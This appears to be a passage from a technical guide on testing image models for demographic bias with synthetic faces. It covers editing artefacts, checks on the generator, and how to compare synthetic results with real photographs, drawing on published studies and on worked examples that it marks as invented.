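| ResNet-50 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 5.3% |
| Swin-T | 16.1% | 81.3% | 4.8% |
| ClipCap | 8.7% | 68.0% | 5.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 4.4% | 21.7% | 5.6% |

With the mixed training data, Swin-T predicted 3.2 men per woman in the original test pictures but 0.6 after the generator redrew the body parts. This happened because most of the photographs showed men, so most of the added edits showed women, and traces of editing became associated with women. When the generator had redrawn everybody, the traces were equally common in both sexes and so did not indicate a person's sex.

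The same reasoning applies to test images, even if the detector has never learned to associate edits with a group. Suppose the detector finds 94% of smiles in untouched portraits and 91% in edited ones, regardless of who is shown. A tester who starts with portraits of White women, uses them unchanged for that cell and edits them for the other seven will find a 3-point gap between White women and everyone else. If the editor also redraws the portraits of White women, the detection rate will be 91% in all eight cells.

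This cancellation works only if the traces are equally strong in every cell. Redrawing a White woman as a White woman may take fewer changes than redrawing her as a Black man. To address this, the tester can choose the 500 base faces about equally from the eight cells, so that every cell contains a similar mix of light and heavy edits. The tester can also adapt Hirota and colleagues' test by having the editor redraw a patch of hair or an ear in every image, leaving the mouth unchanged. If the detection rates stay the same, the detector probably does not respond to traces in those areas, but it could still respond to traces around the mouth, where it presumably gets most of its information.

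### Re-rendering a face without changing its group

Sending a face through the editor without asking for a different group measures the effect of editing more directly. In an invented example, the detector finds the smile in 94% of the original portraits of White women, in 92% after the editor has redrawn them as White women, and in 87% after it has redrawn them as South Asian women. The originals and the South Asian versions differ by 7 points, but 2 of those points come from editing alone. The fair comparison is between the two edited versions, which differ by 5 points.

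Researchers who build image editors use a similar check called *composition*. If $F(x,a,b)$ is the result of editing image $x$ from group $a$ to group $b$, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines composition as

$$\text{Comp}=L_1\left(x,\,F(x,a,a)\right)$$

where $L_1$ is the total absolute difference between the pixels of two images. It also defines *reversibility*, which measures the difference after changing the group and changing it back:

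$$\text{Rev}=L_1\left(x,\,F(F(x,a,b),b,a)\right)$$

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) points out that the right answer is known when testing composition, because an edit that changes nothing should return the original image. The pixel difference and the change in the detector's score should therefore both be close to zero. A change of group has no such reference, since nobody has a photograph of what a White woman would look like as a South Asian woman. For the smile test, the change in the detector's score is more useful than the pixel difference, because a tiny change at the corner of the mouth can matter more than a large one in the background.

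An editor can pass these checks and still be unsuitable. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a program that always returns the original image would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) found that, on photographs of celebrities, the more information the model kept from the original, the less often it succeeded in changing a smile or adding glasses.

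Some editing methods pass this test by design. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* proves that its method returns exactly the same image when the requested attribute is already present, because two calculations cancel out. This property is useful, but it does not show what the method does when the request is a real change. The return trip can also miss unwanted changes. If the editor adds lipstick when it makes a face female and removes it when it makes the face male again, the final image matches the original and the test does not detect the lipstick.

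The generator's settings also matter. Many diffusion models use *guidance*, which strengthens the influence of the request. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not report composition, the test of an edit with no change, because its method guides the attributes that change differently from those that stay the same, and such an edit gives no basis for dividing them. Switching guidance off would make the test possible, but the procedure tested would differ from the one used for real edits.

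A stricter check is to have the editor replace each White woman's face with a different White woman's, keeping the same smile. This edit is about as large as a change of ethnicity, so it should leave similarly strong traces. If the detection rate falls by 5 points here too, the original gap probably comes from replacing faces rather than from ethnicity. If it stays at 92%, replacing faces does not lower the rate for White women, but the editor may still draw South Asian women less well.

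#### False alarms with a re-rendered comparison

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how often such tests go wrong. It compares several methods for testing whether models that diagnose chest X-rays respond to a patient's self-reported race. One method takes the difference between a model's answers on a re-rendered X-ray and on a version with the race changed. The paper also evaluates the methods on artificial data, where each of 1,000 models had a known response to the attribute under test.

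At a 5% significance level, a test should flag about 5% of the models that do not respond to the attribute. On some of the artificial tasks, comparison with a re-rendered image flagged at least 25% of the models in the least biased group. Ma and colleagues' method, which is designed to better separate the attribute from the rest of the image, flagged 22.0% of them on average. On two collections of real X-rays, the figures were 15.3% and 14.7%.

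Not all of these are false alarms, because the least biased group included models whose expected answer stayed the same in as few as 80% of cases, so some of them did respond to the attribute. For the real X-rays, the researchers also used their own generator to decide which models were least biased, so an error in the generator could affect both the test and the standard they judged it by. The results still suggest that a small p-value from generated images is weaker evidence than the same p-value from perfectly matched images.

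### Using classifiers to find hidden differences

Classifiers can help find artefacts that people overlook. For each cell, the tester collects photographs of real people, gives them the same size, crop and compression as the generated images, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If the AUROC is 0.75 for White women and 0.95 for South Asian women, the generated images of South Asian women are easier to distinguish from photographs, and the tester should find out why before interpreting a difference in concept predictions between the two groups.

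A difference in scores may have a harmless explanation. The photographs of South Asian women might come from a website where everyone poses in front of the same wall, or the generated faces in that cell might be too alike. Equal scores do not prove equal quality either. A classifier could separate real from generated images equally well in two cells because of blurred mouths in one and oddly shaped ears in the other, but only the blurred mouths would be likely to affect a smile detector. The classifier could also miss a trace of the generator that the smile detector responds to.

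Another classifier can check whether the cells differ, using only the parts of the image that should be the same. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, with four collections of real photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. They trained classifiers to predict a person's sex from only one feature: the colours in a picture reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, the lighting, a list of the objects, or the background with the person blacked out. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 71% to 81% from objects, 58% to 66% from backgrounds, and 56% to 68% from colours. From lighting, it was close to 50% in three of the four collections.

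Every version of a face in a matched set should have the same background, so a classifier that sees only the background should do no better than chance at predicting sex or ethnicity. If it can tell White women from South Asian women with the faces blacked out, the editor has changed something besides the face. All versions of a base face have to be together in either the training images or the test images, since otherwise the classifier might recognise the background. This check can reveal a difference that no annotator thought to look for, but it misses differences in the blacked-out area, such as lipstick.

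### Small changes to colour and background

A difference between images does not necessarily affect the model under test. To measure the effect, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs slightly and recalculated the gender gap. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blurred the background or blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects. They used simple image processing because a generator might have introduced its own biases. Most of the tests used models that answer questions about a picture, such as whether the person could become a teacher. In these tests, the gap was the difference between men and women in the share of "yes" answers.

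Changing the brightness altered the gap by less than 10% in every case. Blurring the background and hiding objects had much larger effects. A weak blur changed the gap of the model LLaVA-OneVision by 166% on one collection, and hiding 10% of the objects changed the gap of Qwen2-VL by 41%. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when objects were hidden.

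A small change can look large when expressed as a percentage. For example, a 166% change in a gap of 1 percentage point is less than 2 points. The researchers left out gaps below half a point for this reason, but changes in the remaining gaps would be easier to interpret in percentage points.

They recommend reporting a model's sensitivity to these changes alongside its gap, and suggest combining the two into one score:

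$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average relative change in the gap and $\alpha$ is a weight that the researcher chooses. By their account, a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. But setting $\alpha=1$ gives scores of 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model gets the better score. The scores match their judgement only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2, so reporting the gap and its relative change separately is clearer.

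In the smile test, the tester can slightly shift the colours of all the images or blur their backgrounds, and recalculate the gap after each change. With matched images, the gap should hardly move, because the change is the same in every cell. If the gap falls from 5 points to 1 when every face has the same plain grey background, differences in the backgrounds probably caused most of it. If it stays at 5 points, the background is an unlikely cause. The gap could still come from the face itself, such as a weaker smile, which replacing the background doesn't change.

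### A second generator

Different generators may make different mistakes, so a gap between groups that appears with two generators is less likely to come from a fault in one. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to a test of social bias. They used FLUX to generate pictures of people with many identities doing 75 activities, such as cooking or programming, and combined the pictures into more than 30 million pairs. They showed the pairs to models with questions such as which person to hire as a cook, and recorded how often the models chose each identity.

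To check whether the results depended on FLUX, they repeated the hiring question with pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and described the patterns as broadly consistent. For example, the models rarely chose people presented as Chinese or Russian with either generator. But the check used only 100 pairs, all showing people cooking. Those 200 people had to represent many ages, nationalities, religions and other identities, so each identity appeared only a few times.

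Small samples would also make it hard to compare generators in the smile test. With 500 matched pairs, the 5-point gap had a margin of error of about 3 points. With 100 pairs from a second generator, the margin would be about 6.5 points, so a true gap of 5 points could easily be measured as zero or 10. Even with 500 pairs from each generator, gaps of 5 points and 1 point would not differ significantly, because the 4-point difference between them has a margin of about 4.1 points if the two sets of faces are unrelated. Editing the same base faces with both generators should reduce that margin.

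Two generators can also share a fault, especially if they were trained on similar photographs. If smiling South Asian women in those photographs tend to have closed mouths, both generators may draw their smiles that way. Raj and colleagues wanted realistic scenes, so they did not hold backgrounds, lighting or clothing constant. Both generators could therefore have placed the same groups in similar surroundings. The researchers acknowledge that they could not completely separate the generator's effects from those of the models they tested.

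If images from two generators give different results, the tester still does not know which result is right, but the ratings and controls can help explain the difference. For example, if the prediction gap appears only with the first generator's images, and annotators see fainter smiles on South Asian women in those images but not in the second generator's, the most likely cause is how the first generator draws smiles.

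## Whether the results hold for real faces

Suppose the smile detector finds 94% of smiles on generated White women and 89% on generated South Asian women, and no fault in the generator explains the 5-point gap. The weakest conclusion about real people is that the detector also misses more smiles on South Asian women than on White women. A stronger conclusion is that the gap on real faces is also about 5 points. The strongest is that a product built on the detector will miss 5 more smiles in every 100 when South Asian women use it than when White women do. The direction of the gap can hold for real faces even if its size does not, and even if both hold, the errors in actual use may be different.

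### How the conditions of use change the errors

The generated portraits are bright and sharp, but many photographs in use are not. Suppose the detector's rates on real faces depend on the picture as follows (invented figures):

| Photographs | White women | South Asian women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and sharp, as in the test | 94% | 89% | 5 points |
| Dim | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Small and blurred | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

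The test gave the right direction and size for the gap on pictures like its own. But a product that people use mainly in the evening would have a gap closer to 15 points. One that analyses distant faces would have a gap of only 2 points, but it would miss far more smiles in both groups.

The groups may also use the product in different light. If 20% of the White women's photographs and 40% of the South Asian women's were dim, and the rest were bright and sharp, the detection rates would be 91.2% and 79.4%, a gap of almost 12 points. If 20% were dim in both groups, the gap would be 7 points.

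The number of errors also depends on how often people smile. Suppose the detector is run on 1,000 bright photographs of each group, and wrongly reports a smile on 5% of unsmiling White women and 8% of unsmiling South Asian women. If 500 photographs in each group show a smile, the detector misses 30 smiles on White women and 55 on South Asian women, and reports 25 and 40 false smiles. If only 100 show a smile, it misses 6 and 11, and reports 45 and 72 false smiles. The detector makes more errors on South Asian women in both cases, but in the second case most of the difference comes from false smiles.

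Image quality can change which group has the highest error rate. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness, resolution and pose of synthetic faces, then had software search for each face in a gallery of 167. Blur, darkness, low resolution and high contrast made the software miss more people who were in the gallery, and the group it missed most often varied with the kind of damage. The software most often misidentified people who were not in the gallery when images were close to their original quality. These faces were all synthetic and the task was identification, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about smiles in real photographs.

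### Generated and real faces in forensic work

The most thorough comparison of real and synthetic faces also concerns identity. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, a November 2026 study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Geradts tested software that judges whether two photographs show the same person.

A *face recogniser* gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. If its user accepts every pair above some threshold as a match, the *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that the recogniser accepts. Courts increasingly want to know how strong the evidence is, which a *likelihood ratio* expresses:

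$$LR=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same person})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different people})}$$

Suppose a certain score occurs in 20% of comparisons of the same person and 0.1% of comparisons of different people, which gives a likelihood ratio of 200. If different people in the suspect's ethnic group get that score 0.2% of the time, the correct ratio for this suspect is 100, and the court has been given a ratio twice as high as it should be.

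Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, varying their gender and age. Each had a passport photo, and an image editor placed them in 13 everyday situations, such as a shop or a street at night. Geradts also reduced the quality of these pictures to resemble security-camera stills, and simulated video from six types of camera. Eight recognisers, one of them a commercial system used in forensic practice, then made 689,484 comparisons. When a comparison paired two different people, they always had the same ancestry and gender. For each type of image, Geradts set the threshold so that the overall false match rate was 0.1%.

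The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On camera stills and video, false match rates for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces were two to three times the average, while those for European faces were close to zero. Fifteen of the 18 groups deviated from the average in the same direction in all seven systems with complete results.

Geradts measured the effect on evidence by converting scores to likelihood ratios twice, once with a single formula for everybody and once with a separate formula for each group. The *shift* is the average difference between the two results on a logarithmic scale, relative to the average over all groups. A shift of +0.3 means the common formula makes the evidence about twice as strong as it should be, and −0.3 means about half as strong. Shifts ranged from −0.41 for Northern European faces to +0.33 for Indonesian ones, a spread of about 0.75,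 or more than a factor of five in the strength of the evidence.

#### What the real photographs confirmed

Geradts repeated the analysis on three collections of real photographs. FairFace doesn't identify the people in its photographs, so Geradts could use it to measure only false match rates. On 65,351 images of adults, the commercial system's false match rate was 2.5 times the median for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.0 for Black faces and 0.3 for White faces. The *rank correlation* between the groups' false match rates on real and synthetic faces was 0.75 for the edited scenes, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.93. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

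The other two collections, BFW and RFW, contain several photographs of each person. The table gives averages over six of the open-source recognisers:

| Group | False match rate relative to average, BFW | Same, RFW | Shift, BFW | Shift, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

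Geradts concludes that the direction of the bias comes from the recognisers rather than the generator. The evidence is strong for Indian and White faces, which are on the same side of the average in every column. It is weaker for Black faces, whose false match rate was below average in BFW and well above it in RFW. Geradts mentions such a change between collections only for Asian faces.

The size of the spread in likelihood ratios varied much more. Across the recognisers, it was 0.77 to 1.17 on BFW but only 0.21 to 0.36 on RFW, whose clearer images leave less room for error. The BFW figures look close to the synthetic estimate of 0.75, but the match is less impressive because that estimate is the range over 18 groups, BFW has only four, and a range usually grows as groups are added.

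The results also depended on the generator. When Geradts gave the same 1,008 descriptions to a second generator, FLUX.2 [klein], the spread fell from 0.70–0.94 to 0.37–0.48. Among the 593 people left in both sets after near-duplicates were removed, it fell by only about a third, from 0.83–1.00 to 0.52–0.65. The order of the groups also matched real faces less closely with the second generator (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.46) than with the first (0.75 to 0.82). Geradts therefore advises always including at least one set of real faces and a second generator, and not presenting the synthetic figures as the size of a system's bias in casework.

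All these results are about face matching, so applying them to concept predictions is an inference. A false match depends on how similar the recogniser rates two faces, while a missed smile depends on a single face, mostly the mouth. A smile detector's error rates could easily rank the groups differently. The size of the gap between groups probably also depends on the generator and image quality, but Geradts did not test this for smile detection.

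### When generated people look too much alike

One reason the size varies is that generators make some groups *over-uniform*, with less variety than real groups have. Geradts removed anyone who looked too similar to another generated person. With the generator Z-Image-Turbo, this removed 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones. If different people in a group look almost the same, even an unbiased recogniser will accept more false matches in that group. Across the groups, uniformity and false match rate correlated at 0.71.

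Some of the difference between groups may come from the face recogniser Geradts used to find the near-duplicates, because recognisers also give higher similarity scores to different people from some real groups. To account for this, Geradts compared each synthetic group with real faces of the same group in FairFace. The synthetic faces were more alike than the real ones, and this excess was still about twice as large for the non-white groups as for the white ones.

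Some generators have a setting that affects how much the faces vary. StyleGAN3, which Cuellar and colleagues used, has a *truncation* parameter between 0 and 1. Lower values pull every face towards the average of the training photographs, which tends to make the faces look cleaner but more alike. At 0, the generator always returns the average face.

Faces that are too similar affect a smile test differently, since the detector never compares two people. They mainly make the test less informative than the number of images suggests. Suppose the editor turns 500 varied base faces into South Asian women who each resemble one of about 50 facial types. A detection rate of 89% has a margin of error of about 3 points with 500 distinct faces, but almost 9 points with 50. A mouth shape that confuses the detector could also recur in dozens of images and create a gap that would be much smaller among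 real South Asian women.

The tester can check for this by calculating the similarity between different people in each cell, first for the generated faces and then for real ones. The comparison with real faces of the same group is essential for the same reason as with Geradts' near-duplicates.

### Detection rates for melanoma

A study of skin cancer measures something closer to what a smile test measures. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on a public archive of skin images and used it to generate 850 pictures of melanoma for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type, or 81,600 in all. They ran three existing melanoma classifiers on these pictures and on real ones from the MILK10K collection. Every synthetic picture was meant to show a melanoma, so the share that a classifier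 flagged is its detection rate.

| Classifier | Men, synthetic | Women, synthetic | Men, real | Women, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6.0% | 4.9% | 24.3% | 18.1% |
| MelaNet | 67.1% | 65.9% | 63.0% | 54.2% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 42.7% | 52.6% | 37.3% | 53.0% |

The sex gap had the same direction on synthetic and real images for all three classifiers, including the one that did better on women. This is encouraging, but all three would match by chance one time in eight. The gaps were larger on real images for all three. MelaNet's was 8.8 points on real images and 1.2 on synthetic ones, and DeepGuide's was 6.2 and 1.1.

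Watanabe and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The published rates are consistent with a real test set of 284 men and 166 women, which would give MelaNet's 8.8-point gap a margin of error of about 9 points. There are too few real images to tell whether the true gap is close to the synthetic one or many times larger.

For skin type, the results did not agree even on direction, as no classifier had the same best or worst skin type on both kinds of image. Small numbers may again be part of the reason. All three classifiers' detection rates for the lightest type are exact multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the real set had as few as 16 such images. But all three did worst on type IV in the synthetic images and none did in the real ones, which suggests that the generator drew melanomas less clearly on that skin type.

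Watanabe and colleagues conclude that synthetic images can be used for fairness testing because the trends were similar. For skin type, however, the similarity they describe is in which classifier performed best overall. That result could help a buyer choose between classifiers, but a developer could not use it to identify the patients for whom a classifier performs poorly.

### A reported correlation above 0.85

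*GANDiff FR* makes a stronger claim about transfer to real faces. It tests three face recognisers on 10,000 synthetic faces from five groups, and reports that the differences between groups correlate with those in three collections of real photographs, at 0.89 for RFW, 0.92 for BUPT and 0.85 for CASIA-WebFace.

These three numbers are nearly all the evidence. The paper does not give confidence intervals or the number of points behind each correlation. It also does not explain how the groups were matched, which is not obvious because the synthetic faces include a Hispanic group and RFW has only African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. If each point is one group, the RFW correlation rests on at most four points, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to almost 1. More points, such as one for each combination of group and recogniser, would narrow the interval, but those points would not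 be independent because the three recognisers were tested on the same faces.

Another problem is that CASIA-WebFace has no human labels for ethnicity, and its creators said nothing about its diversity, according to *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023). Huber and colleagues had to estimate ethnicity with a classifier that was about 91% accurate in their own test. *GANDiff FR* does not explain where its group labels came from.

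Even a perfect correlation would not show that the synthetic and real gaps are the same size. If the synthetic gaps for four groups are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the real ones are 5, 10, 15 and 20, the correlation is 1, although every real gap is five times as large.

### Smiles, pain and other facial concepts

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the same gap between groups in detecting a smile, or any other expression, on both controlled synthetic faces and real photographs. The three closest studies each differ from such a test in an important way.

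For pain, Taati and colleagues compared their synthetic results with an earlier report on the same detector. On synthetic faces, its AUROC was lower for men than for women. On real faces, its pain scores correlated with human ratings at 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women. The detector did worse for men in both cases, but the sizes of the gaps can't be compared because the measures differ. Taati and colleagues suggest that their larger set of faces revealed a bias that the real data were too limited to show. That is plausible, since one of the detector's two real training collections included few men.

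Taati and colleagues also found that adding synthetic older faces to the training data raised average precision for pain detection in real older adults by 2.4 percentage points. Average precision measures how well a model ranks true cases above others. The synthetic expressions therefore share some features with real expressions of pain, but they could still be stronger in some groups than in others.

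Hausladen and colleagues compared CLIP's social judgements of synthetic faces with its judgements of real photographs from two collections, FairFace (38,744 photographs) and UTKFace (14,630). Six summary measures, including several of bias, were similar for synthetic and real faces, which the researchers took as a sign that their synthetic faces were suitable. But the detailed patterns differed. For example, CLIP associated older Black women less with competence than younger ones in the synthetic faces, and this trend with age was far less clear in the photographs.

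Hausladen and colleagues argue that differences in expression, lighting and pose hid the pattern in the photographs. They may be right, but the pattern in the synthetic images could also come from the 100 base faces or from the way the generator ages Black women. Choosing between these explanations would require real photographs labeled for expression, lighting and pose, and neither collection has those labels.

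Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the same change to synthetic and real faces, though to test programs that rate how attractive or well made an image is. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 54 generated pictures and 210 FairFace photographs by up to 15 points on a lightness scale and changed nothing else. One program, LAION-Aesthetics, scored the generated pictures clearly higher when the skin was darker. It scored the real photographs lower after either change, but slightly favored lighter skin over darker. The measure of preference was −0.211 for the generated pictures and +0.032 for the photographs.

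Xu compared generated and real faces in 12 ways, using four programs and three measures. The effect reversed in four comparisons, was significant only on synthetic faces in two, and kept its direction but shrank in two. In one comparison it was significant only on real faces, and in the other three it was not statistically clear on either kind of face. Xu blames the way the generator renders different skin tones. Xu made the same change to both kinds of face, so the explanation must lie in the original pictures. For instance, if the generated faces were too bright, darkening them would have improved them. The 54 generated pictures came from only nine combinations of scene and random seed, so another generator might have given a different result. Still, the experiment shows that an effect can reverse on real faces even with careful control within each image.

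### Choosing photographs for the anchor

Because there is little evidence that gaps generally transfer from synthetic to real faces, the tester also needs to check the detector on real photographs. These should show both smiling and unsmiling people from every cell, and should not come from the detector's or the generator's training data. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) illustrates the risk of reusing training data, though for tabular data rather than images. Synthetic records looked valid far more often when researchers checked them against the records used to generate them than against held-out real records.

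*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one candidate, FHIBE. The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. They agreed to let their pictures be used to evaluate AI, were paid for them, and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The labels also cover skin tone, hair, lighting, camera position and distance, so a tester can check whether these differ between groups.

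FHIBE has limits as an anchor for the smile test:

- **Small groups.** Pronouns, age, detailed ancestry and skin tone together divide the images into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. A tester can compare the eight broad cells but few finer combinations.
- **Uneven geography.** About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4% from Europe and 6% from North America. The White cells may therefore be small.
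- **Easy pictures.** People are generally close to the camera and near the centre of the frame. For many tasks, models do better on FHIBE than on photographs collected from the web.
- **Changing contents.** People can withdraw their pictures at any time, so the tester should record which version they used.

If one cell has too few photographs, filling it from another collection can bias the comparison. For example, if the White women come from a studio collection and the South Asian women from FHIBE, any difference between the collections will look like a difference between the groups. It is safer to repeat the whole comparison separately in each collection. Taking new photographs avoids the problem but is expensive. The FHIBE team spent almost $308,500 to collect 28,703 images, of which it kept about a third, and about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and software.

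A second collection of real photographs is worthwhile even when the first is large enough, because results can differ between collections. Xiang and colleagues tested models that find people in pictures and found that they were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on another collection, FACET. For one of the models, the difference on FHIBE came mainly from pictures in which part of the body was hidden. Among people who were mostly visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

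### Labelling both sets in the same way

The people who judged the generated faces should judge the real ones with the same questions, ideally with both sets mixed in one random order. Otherwise a difference in results between the sets may come from the labels. For example, if a collection of real faces counts any raised lip corner as a smile, but the tester counted only clear smiles on the generated faces, the real set will have more faint smiles labeled as smiles, and the detector will seem to do worse on it.

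Comparing the synthetic and real faces requires perceived ethnicity for both, so the tester still needs annotators' reports for FHIBE, even though it includes self-reported ancestry. The tester can then repeat the real-face analysis with self-reported ancestry, which is the better basis for telling South Asian women how the detector performs for them.

The tester should also crop and resize all the pictures the same way, and have annotators rate the strength of each smile. If there are several photographs of the same person, the bootstrap should resample people rather than photographs, as it resampled base faces in the synthetic test.

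### Comparing signs, ranks and sizes

Before looking at the real results, the tester writes down which pairs of cells to compare and how large a difference between the synthetic and real gaps would matter. Suppose the anchor has 200 smiling people in each cell, with one photograph each, and the detector gives these results (invented figures):

| Cell | Synthetic detection rate | Real detection rate |
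|---|---|---|
| White women | 94% | 91% |
| White men | 93% | 88% |
| East Asian women | 92% | 90% |
| Black women | 91% | 86% |
| East Asian men | 90% | 87% |
| South Asian women | 89% | 84% |
| Black men | 87% | 85% |
| South Asian men | 82% | 80% |

The gap between White and South Asian women runs in the same direction on generated and real faces, at 5 points on generated faces and 7 points on real ones. Because the photographs show unrelated people, the real gap has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Its interval runs from just above 0 to about 13, so the gap is only barely larger than chance could explain.

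For the *ranks*, the tester orders the cells from best to worst in each set. If $d$ is the difference between a cell's two ranks and $n$ is the number of cells, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times6}{8\times63}=0.93$$

White women are first in both lists, South Asian men are last, and each of the other six cells moves by one place. This agreement is less certain than it looks, because each real detection rate has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points and the five cells in the middle of the real list differ by only 4 points in total. Another 200 people per cell could easily put those five in a different order, so the tester should recalculate the correlation in each bootstrap sample and report its interval.

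For the *size*, the tester subtracts one gap from the other. The two sets contain different faces, so the margin of the difference combines the margins of both gaps:

$$7-5=2\quad\text{with a margin of}\quad\sqrt{2.9^2+6.4^2}\approx7\text{ points}$$

The real gap could be anywhere from 5 points smaller than the synthetic one to 9 points larger, so calling the two gaps "consistent" would be true but almost meaningless. A real-face anchor with a few hundred people per cell is therefore mainly useful for checking the direction of large gaps. With 1,000 people per cell, the margin of error would fall to about 3 points for the real gap and about 4 points for the difference between the two gaps.

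### When the two sets disagree

Suppose the real gap is almost 12 points because more of the South Asian women's photographs are dim, as in the first example. The tester can weight the photographs so that each cell has the same share of dim ones, which reduces the gap to 7 points. Using only the bright photographs reduces it to 5, the same as on the generated faces. The synthetic test gave the correct gap for bright portraits, and the rest of the real gap comes from conditions it left out. The same method works for smile strength or camera distance if the collection has enough photographs of each kind.

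If the gap appears only on generated faces, the tester should first check the generator, using the smile ratings and the images made with a second editor. The real photographs may also explain the difference. If the South Asian women in the collection smile more broadly than the White women, their smiles are easier to detect, which could hide the detector's weakness. Comparing only smiles of equal strength would reveal this. If the interval around the gap on real faces is wide, the real and generated results may not disagree.

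A gap that appears only on real faces may come from a confounder. Hair length, for example, probably explained much of the difference between the results on the parliament portraits and those on Balakrishnan and colleagues' generated faces. The gap may also come from features the generator rarely draws, such as missing teeth, deep wrinkles or a hand near the mouth. The tester can look through the smiles the detector missed in the photographs, find features the generated faces lack, and add them to every cell in the next set.

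When the gaps in the generated and real sets have opposite signs and both are statistically clear, neither set alone shows which group the detector works worse for. To help find the cause, the tester can darken the skin slightly in both sets, as Xu did, and compare how the scores change. If the scores move in opposite directions, the sets differ in some property that affects the detector, such as brightness. If they move in the same direction, skin tone is an unlikely reason for the disagreement, and the tester can check face shape, hair and the smiles next.

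To measure errors in use, the tester needs a random sample of the pictures that the product processes, taken with permission and labelled with the same questions. An anchor can't replace this sample, even if it agrees with the synthetic test, because people chose its photographs for another purpose. The sample has to include pictures in which the detector reported no smile, because those include the smiles it missed.
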